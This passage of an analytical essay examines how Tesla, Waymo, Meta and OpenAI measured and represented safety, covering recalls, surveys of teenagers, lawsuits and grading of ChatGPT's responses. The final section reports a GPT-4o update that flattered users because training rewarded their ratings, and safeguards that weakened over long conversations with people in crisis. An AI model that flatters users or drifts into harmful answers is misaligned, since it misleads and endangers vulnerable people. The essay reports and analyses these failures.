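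A verdict about one crash cannot show how often the warnings failed, and few other juries have heard the evidence because Tesla has usually settled such cases before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck at about 70 miles per hour in California in 2023, killing the driver. In an earlier ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. The plaintiffs also relied on a statement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that Autopilot was probably better than a human driver. A ruling before trial decides only which claims can go forward, but this one identified a real conflict between Tesla's manual, which told drivers that the car needed them, and its product name and chief executive, which suggested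 that it hardly did.

### How Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. At Waymo's published rates, that is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can't explain a difference of that size, so the main question is whether the human figure is a fair comparison.

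Waymo's researchers calculate a crash rate for human drivers by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in the areas where its taxis operate by the miles people drove there in ordinary passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways. They then adjust for where the taxis go within each city, because busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs. They also correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They compare the result with the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA, counting every crash with an injury, including minor ones and ones that somebody else caused.

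The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to dispute because it rests on a national estimate and makes human drivers look worse. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The other main objection is that the average human driver sets a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly answered this with insurance claims covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, because people generally claim against the party they blame.

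These results rest on small numbers, with two injury claims against Waymo where the researchers expected 26. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not independent. But the claims come from injured people and their lawyers, who have good reason to report a crash, and the claims data agree with the police records. Outsiders can also recalculate much of Waymo's result, because the company publishes its crash data for download. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its crashes as confidential, which makes similar work on its cars much harder.

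The engineer Philip Koopman, who studies driverless-car safety, has long objected that Waymo has not driven enough miles to establish its rate of deaths, and its 270 million miles are still too few.

The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it can't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers there. By 2026 the company was carrying passengers on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

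### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why some of its taxis failed to do so. Waymo's software had long included features to stop the taxis from delaying public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a taxi had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the taxi as an obstacle to the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

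Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. In October NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus as children got off. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because, by its count, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company's internal Field Safety Committee ordered an update outside the normal schedule. Every taxi had the update by 17 November.

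A week later Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles and stated that it had already applied the remedy to all of them.

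By early January 2026 the Austin district knew of 20 violations, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and later that month Education Week (2026) reported 23. The district said some had occurred after the December recall.

One of the January cases shows that a danger can remain even when a fix works. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes an empty Waymo taxi that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The taxi then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Nothing in this account suggests that the software treated the taxi as an obstacle again,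 so the November update may have fixed that fault. The taxi still passed the bus illegally because the employee, who was there to catch the software's mistakes, gave it the wrong answer.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Waymo's taxis may well do better than people on average, but that would not mean the company had solved the problem.

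On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its taxis' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the remedy failed.

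Even if most of the violations came after Waymo finished replacing the faulty release, the weekly rate could have fallen a good deal, because that release was in wide use for about two months and the period since then has been several times as long. Still, parents and bus drivers who heard in December 2025 that Waymo had applied the remedy to every taxi would not have expected most of the violations to come afterward.

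### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones, according to the company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had taken measures to improve its response to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

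The committee restricted freeway driving again, and in June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when it detected one. Waymo began returning its taxis to freeways on 25 June and had updated the last of them by 29 June. Gizmodo quotes Waymo's announcement that it was resuming freeway service everywhere, "including areas with construction", after updates "designed to improve performance" there. The wording is careful, since an update can improve performance without making it good enough. But by sending taxis back into those areas, Waymo was also giving an assurance that the remaining risk was acceptable.

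Between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents in closed lanes, and on 9 November three taxis entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, on another Bay Area freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

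California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The department noted that the incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. The California restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

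On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, both of which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still developing a remedy and keeping its taxis off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a taxi that had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

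Waymo's internal controls had some effect. Its Field Safety Committee had the authority to stop freeway driving and used it twice in the spring, before any reported injury and without an order from a regulator. The committee's decisions to resume were less reliable. Taxis entered construction zones again about a month after the April restriction and about three months after the June update.

### Average safety and a particular fix

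Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with its failed fixes, because a fleet can repeat the same dangerous mistake with little effect on its average. There are 53 known incidents: 24 in freeway closures, 23 at school buses in Austin and 6 at school buses in Atlanta. If every one had injured somebody and had belonged in Waymo's comparison, the company's total would rise from about 180 injury crashes to about 235, and its rate would still be 77% below that of human drivers.

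Restricting Waymo's taxis might lead to more injuries than it prevents if passengers ride with human drivers instead. This is a serious argument for judging the taxis only by their average safety on city streets, where the evidence for Waymo is strong. It is much weaker for freeways, which the benchmark leaves out. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Most of the benefit of safer driving is spread thinly over everyone on the road, while a taxi in a closed lane endangers a road crew that put out cones to protect itself.

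Waymo stressed that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. That is good news, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. The chance that such an incident ends in a collision could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence.

Waymo could test whether a fix works far more easily than it could establish its rate of deaths. For school buses, the relevant rate is violations per bus encountered, not per mile driven. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A fleet of 3,000 taxis might meet that many stopped buses within weeks during the school year. In its filing on the school bus recall, Waymo wrote that the update passed "successful validation", but gave neither the number of encounters in the test nor the rates of violation before and after. The company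 presumably has these figures or could extract them from its taxis' recordings. Publishing them after each fix would let outsiders see whether violations fell, whereas now they know only when Waymo finished installing the software.

Even good figures would apply only to the situations that Waymo had tested. Construction crews arrange cones and signs in many ways, and a taxi that handles one layout may fail at another. The incidents also had different causes. Taxis missed ramp signs in Phoenix and drove between cones near San Francisco, and a remote employee gave the wrong answer in the Austin bus incident. Each update may have removed the cause that Waymo's engineers had found, but road crews and schools need to know that no other cause will lead taxis to enter closed lanes or fail to stop for buses.

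Keeping the taxis off freeways does give road crews that protection, because it works even if nobody understands why the software fails. The Austin school district asked Waymo for a similar control in November 2025, requesting that it not drive during the hours when children travel to and from school. The district asked again in January, after more violations.

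## Meta and the safety of teenagers on Instagram

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had to choose what to count, as Waymo did with its school bus fix. For years Meta has published figures on how rarely people on Instagram see content that breaks its rules. Its staff also asked users about their experiences, and teenagers reported bad ones far more often than a parent would have guessed from those figures.

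Both sets of figures may well be accurate. Meta's published numbers were mostly correct, but they measured something narrower than the public understood. In March 2026, however, a jury in New Mexico found that the company had misled people about how safe its platforms were.

### What Meta published

Meta's main public measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers check a random sample of views for content that broke its rules. A post therefore counts more the more often it is viewed. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram.

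This is a better measure than the number of posts a company deletes, which can rise because moderators are working harder or because users are behaving worse. Meta has compared it to testing the air for pollutants. The comparison is fair, but both measures are averages, so they can be low even when some people are heavily exposed.

Measured prevalence also depends on what Meta's rules prohibit and what reviewers can recognize. Meta acknowledged that its bullying figure covered only content that reviewers could identify as bullying without hearing from the person targeted. For example, a reviewer who sees "nice outfit" under a girl's photo cannot tell that her classmates are mocking her.

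### What teenagers told Meta

Arturo Béjar managed engineers working on user safety at Facebook until 2015. He came back in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances on the app. In 2021 Instagram's researchers surveyed users about their experiences over the previous seven days. Béjar told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within that week.

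Meta's senior managers had these results. In October 2021 Béjar emailed survey findings to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other executives, and he testified that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta kept publishing its prevalence figures but did not publish the survey. After Béjar's testimony, the company said such surveys were one part of its safety work and had led to new features, including warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment.

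### How both figures can be accurate

Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each see 1,000 posts, comments and messages in a week, and that 130 of the teenagers receive one unwanted sexual message. Those messages make up 0.013% of the million views. The company could truthfully report that 99.987% of views were free of unwanted sexual messages, even though about one teenager in eight received one that week.

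The published figure would probably be lower still, because many unwanted advances don't break any rules. The same message asking a 14-year-old whether she has a boyfriend may be harmless from a classmate and alarming from a 40-year-old stranger. If reviewers found that one in four of the 130 messages broke the rules, prevalence would be about 0.003%.

The same arithmetic can be done for bullying, where real figures are available for both prevalence and the survey. At 5.5 rule-breaking views per 10,000, a teenager who sees 1,000 items a week would see one about every two weeks. If chance alone decided who saw them, 42% of these teenagers would see at least one in any given week. According to a complaint that a group of states filed against Meta in 2023, about 28% of users in the company's survey said they had seen bullying on Instagram in the previous seven days. The survey result is therefore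 unsurprising given the prevalence figure, but hardly any parent who read "0.05%" would have done the calculation.

Parents want to know how likely something bad is to happen to their child. The survey addresses this because it counts children. Prevalence is based on views, so to estimate a child's risk from it, a parent would also need to know how much content a teenager views and whether the harmful content reaches everyone or the same few people repeatedly.

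The survey's 13% may be too high, because people who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer questions about it. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 7%, which is still one teenager in 14 every week. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance, so the 13% includes both clumsy flirting and attempts at abuse. The weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one either. Over a year, the share would stay at 13% if the same teenagers were targeted every week, but nearly everyone would be affected if the targets were random each week. Meta could have narrowed this range by surveying the same users again.

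Prevalence still helps Meta's moderators tell whether they are removing rule-breaking posts before many people see them. Reviewers also apply the rules more consistently than users describe their feelings. Meta was entitled to publish the figure, but once executives had the survey, they knew that it left out most of what worried parents, and they could have published the two together.

### The research that Frances Haugen disclosed

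Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began reporting on them in September 2021. On one slide, the company's own researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram, without being prompted, for rising rates of anxiety and depression.

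The slides drew on several studies. One combined interviews of about 40 teenagers and a survey of roughly 2,500 in Britain and the United States. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British users and 6% of the American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

Meta replied that the press had misread the research, mainly by treating percentages of a smaller group as percentages of everyone surveyed. The "one in three" applied only to girls who had already said they had body image problems. Of these, 32% said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better and 46% saw no effect. If half of all girls had such problems, about one in six girls overall would say Instagram made theirs worse. Meta also calculated that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in one study,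 including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Meta was right about the denominators, although its own researchers had written the misleading headline. It was also right that the survey can't show cause and effect, since a girl may be mistaken about why she feels worse. But that objection weakens Meta's reassuring numbers just as much, because the girls who said Instagram helped them were also guessing about causes. Helping some girls also doesn't cancel out harming others. If a product relieves one girl's loneliness and worsens another's eating disorder, the second girl's parents have still learned something important, and even 1% of Instagram's teenage users is many people.

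These slides are weak evidence that Instagram causes mental illness, but much better evidence that people inside the company had identified the danger by 2019 and 2020. The risk was therefore already known when the company made all its later public statements.

### Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers, and Meta's lawyers have relied on the disagreement. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a report by a committee of the National Academies, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences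 in their well-being. Studies of this kind also can't show whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use their phones more.

Better-designed studies have found harm, but it was mostly small and mostly in adults. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times, and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), paid randomly chosen adults to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Those who gave up Instagram felt better by about 0.04 standard deviations.

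An average effect this small is compatible with serious harm to a minority, slight harm to many people, or harm to some that outweighs a benefit to others. For example, if an app lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Few experiments have covered teenagers, so nobody yet knows which of these possibilities is closest to the truth.

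In 2020, Meta ran its own experiment, known internally as Project Mercury. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. It said the method was flawed because participants knew they had quit and might have expected to feel better. That is a real flaw, and Allcott's experiment shares it, but a company that wanted to know the answer could have run a better study. Stopping let Meta keep citing the lack of proof, much as Merck did while it delayed a heart trial of Vioxx.

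The argument about depression doesn't affect the 13% figure, because an unwanted sexual advance to a 14-year-old is harmful whether or not it leads to a later illness.

### Testing the teen safety tools

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which it presented as a way to give parents peace of mind. Teenagers' accounts became private by default, with limits on who could message them and what sensitive content they would see. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Outsiders could test this assurance without seeing Meta's data, by opening accounts as teenagers and trying the tools.

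Béjar tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools with academic researchers and campaign groups, and they published the results as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* in September 2025. They judged that 8 of the tools, or 17%, worked as Meta had described. Another 9 reduced harm but had limitations, and the remaining 30 were either ineffective or no longer available. For instance, when the testers entered slight variations of blocked search terms, Instagram showed them content about eating disorders. Reuters reproduced some of the failures.

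Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. The company said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

The testers weren't neutral. Béjar had been criticizing Meta publicly for two years, and some of the groups behind the report represent parents who blame social media for a child's death. Their tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them, for example by entering a blocked search term and checking whether the content appears.

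The 17% is harder to interpret, because it gives every tool the same weight. Making accounts private by default might prevent more harm than all 30 failed tools would have prevented if they had worked. Meta's frequent statement that it has introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families has the same problem, because it only counts tools. Meta's claim about less unwanted contact is closer to an outcome measure, but Meta gave no numbers in its reply to the report. The most informative evidence would be answers to the old survey question from 13- to 15-year-olds before and after the change. If the 13% had fallen to 4%, for example, the broken tools would matter much less.

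### What the two juries decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, so this verdict bears more directly than the other on the company's assurances. On 24 March 2026 the jurors found against Meta. They concluded that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) gives the penalty as $375 million for 75,000 violations, or $5,000 each, the most the law allows. The total depends largely on how many violations the jurors counted, so it doesn't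 measure how far Meta's statements were from the truth.

The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict a day later, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers, against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, became unable to stop, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. She had also sued Snapchat and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

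The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) shows what the jurors had to decide about Meta. They answered yes to all seven questions, which asked whether

- Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram
- this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
- Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a foreseeable way
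- Meta knew, or should have known, that users would not realize this
- Meta failed to warn them adequately
- a reasonable company would have given a warning or instructions
- the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

None of these questions was about whether Meta had said anything false. Because of the words "should have known", a juror could also answer yes without believing that anyone at Meta was aware of the danger. The verdict supports the view that Meta should have warned its users, but it isn't a finding that the company lied to them.

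The jurors saw internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract children. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one on winning over teenagers, which concluded that "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents show that Meta knew children under 13 were using the app. They provide less evidence about whether using it made the children ill, and Kaley's lawyers had selected them from a very large archive.

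Zuckerberg told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. If people were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" He was proposing continued use as a measure of whether users were all right, and by that measure the 11-year-olds in the memo would be among Instagram's most satisfied users. The measure would be sensible for most products, since people stop going to a restaurant where they dislike the food, but it fails when a child keeps using an app because she finds it hard to stop, which is the situation Kaley's lawyers described.

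Meta and Google argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. They also pointed to medical records indicating that Kaley had suffered abuse at home, and said that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Under the legal standard, the jury could accept some of these points and still find for her, because a "substantial factor" need not be the only or largest cause. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million.

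That sum is negligible for a company of Meta's size. But the case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth, and about 2,000 others were pending. As with the Vioxx and Toyota verdicts, one person's case can't show how often a product harms people.

### Appeals, remedies and settlements

Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, for a new trial, relying partly on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her view that there was "substantial evidence" of what had caused Kaley's harms. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*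 (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July. If a higher court decides that Section 230 covers design features such as endless scrolling, many of the pending lawsuits could fail regardless of the evidence about harm.

In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance by contributing to the state's youth mental health crisis. He ordered it to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Meta must also adopt safety measures for teenagers over the next five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). But Biedscheid declined to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms, according to *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the order. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and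 would appeal.

Biedscheid's finding about the cause of the crisis is more definite than the National Academies committee's reading of the research. A judge has to decide which side has the better evidence without waiting for more studies, while a scientific committee can say that the question remains open. The committee is therefore the better source on whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. But the courts had much better evidence of what Meta knew and what it told people than any published research, because they could demand the company's documents and question its executives.

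Two other trials addressed that second issue. In Tennessee, the state's attorney general told jurors that Meta's staff had learned of the harms through systematic research and that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. In August a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Béjar testified there that internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The states also asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether features meant to stop teenagers overusing the app had worked.

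Meta settled before the Oakland jury could decide the case. On 26 August, in the trial's second week, it agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, while Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Education Week (2026) reported that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so the larger sum is about one month's average revenue. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

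The settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals and school districts. At the end of October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap was then the only defendant left in that trial. A settlement is poor evidence of whether a claim was true, since a company may pay to avoid publicity or a larger loss.

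*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the terms of the August agreement. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and payments. Meta must limit teenagers' access at night, hide the number of likes on their posts by default and let them switch to a chronological feed. Within a year it must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set level of accuracy. This last requirement is unusual because it specifies how well a control has to work. The agreement does not restrict infinite scrolling, one of the features that Kaley's lawyers blamed.

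An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. This is a much stronger independent check than any Instagram had before.

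Meta could carry out every term of the settlement and teenagers could still receive as many sexual advances as before, so the parent's question may remain unanswered. Béjar argued after the settlement that the level of harm "must be independently measured", not just reported by Meta. With access to Meta's data and systems, an auditor could in principle ask a new random sample of 13- to 15-year-olds the 2021 question. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents would probably not see the result.

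## ChatGPT and users in distress

Meta had to survey teenagers to learn what happened to them on Instagram. OpenAI can measure how its chatbot, ChatGPT, behaves more directly, by examining what it wrote to people who mentioned suicide or seemed to be losing touch with reality, but it can't see what those people did next.

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI gave a series of assurances about users in distress. It was often candid about failures, and its figures probably show that ChatGPT's responses improved, but they don't show how often a response still makes things worse. When outside testers posed as teenagers in crisis, the alerts OpenAI had promised to parents rarely arrived.

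### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days, and on 2 May it published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the company scores a model's responses on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, combined with other changes, weakened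 the influence of the score that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and no safety test result blocked it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before release. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and no release test measured it, though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the staff's vague concerns against good test results and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

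The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because flattering users helps a model do well in such a trial. The testers' unease was more informative, though it looked like weaker evidence, because they would probably have been less uneasy about a better model. Their unease was as hard to quantify as Roger Boisjoly's concern about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' judgment. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

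### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI intends ChatGPT to respond with sympathy, refuse to give instructions and suggest a crisis line when someone mentions wanting to hurt themselves. But on 26 August 2025 the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

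This assurance was unusually good because it stated the conditions under which the control might fail. But those conditions probably apply most to people who are isolated and talk to ChatGPT for hours. Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each response to a person in crisis independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that 100 responses are all acceptable is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance is even lower if the safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

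On the day of this admission, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done both, since a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over a long conversation might give many good responses and then a harmful one. Other families have filed similar suits.

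After the admission, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company promised parental controls within a month and released them in September. It was slower to solve the problem of context, and in May 2026 it still described recognizing risks that become clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

### "Mitigated"

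On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would become less restrictive. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He wrote that OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that the permitted content would eventually include erotica for adults.

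Altman's statement may have been literally true, since mitigating a problem only means making it less severe. But he did not say how much risk remained, and many readers would have taken "mitigate" and "safely" together to mean that OpenAI had solved the problem. On the same day, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harms, said that the newer model, GPT-5, gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o (MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025)).

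OpenAI published its evidence thirteen days after Altman's post, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The figures are for a GPT-5 update it had released on 3 October. A "poor" response in the table is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
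| Estimated fall in poor responses in recent real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Hard test conversations handled properly, before and after the update (automated grading) | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fewer poor responses than GPT-4o (clinicians' grading) | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only users whose conversations included explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warned that all these shares were rough because such conversations are rare. For example, if one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector finds that user but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half the people it flags are not in crisis.

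### Who graded the responses

Language models did the automated grading, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI deliberately built the tests from cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Psychiatrists and psychologists from a network of clinicians that OpenAI had set up graded more than 1,800 responses. Other members of the network wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI on its approach. Any two graders agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement. If each grader had called one response in five unacceptable at random, two graders would still have agreed 68% of the time.

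The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other figures suggested. In August the company had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74%, but the clinicians found only a 39% reduction when they compared the updated model with GPT-4o. The figures need not match, because the clinicians judged especially difficult conversations. Still, their figure is probably the best guide to how the model handles such conversations, and it shows a real improvement.

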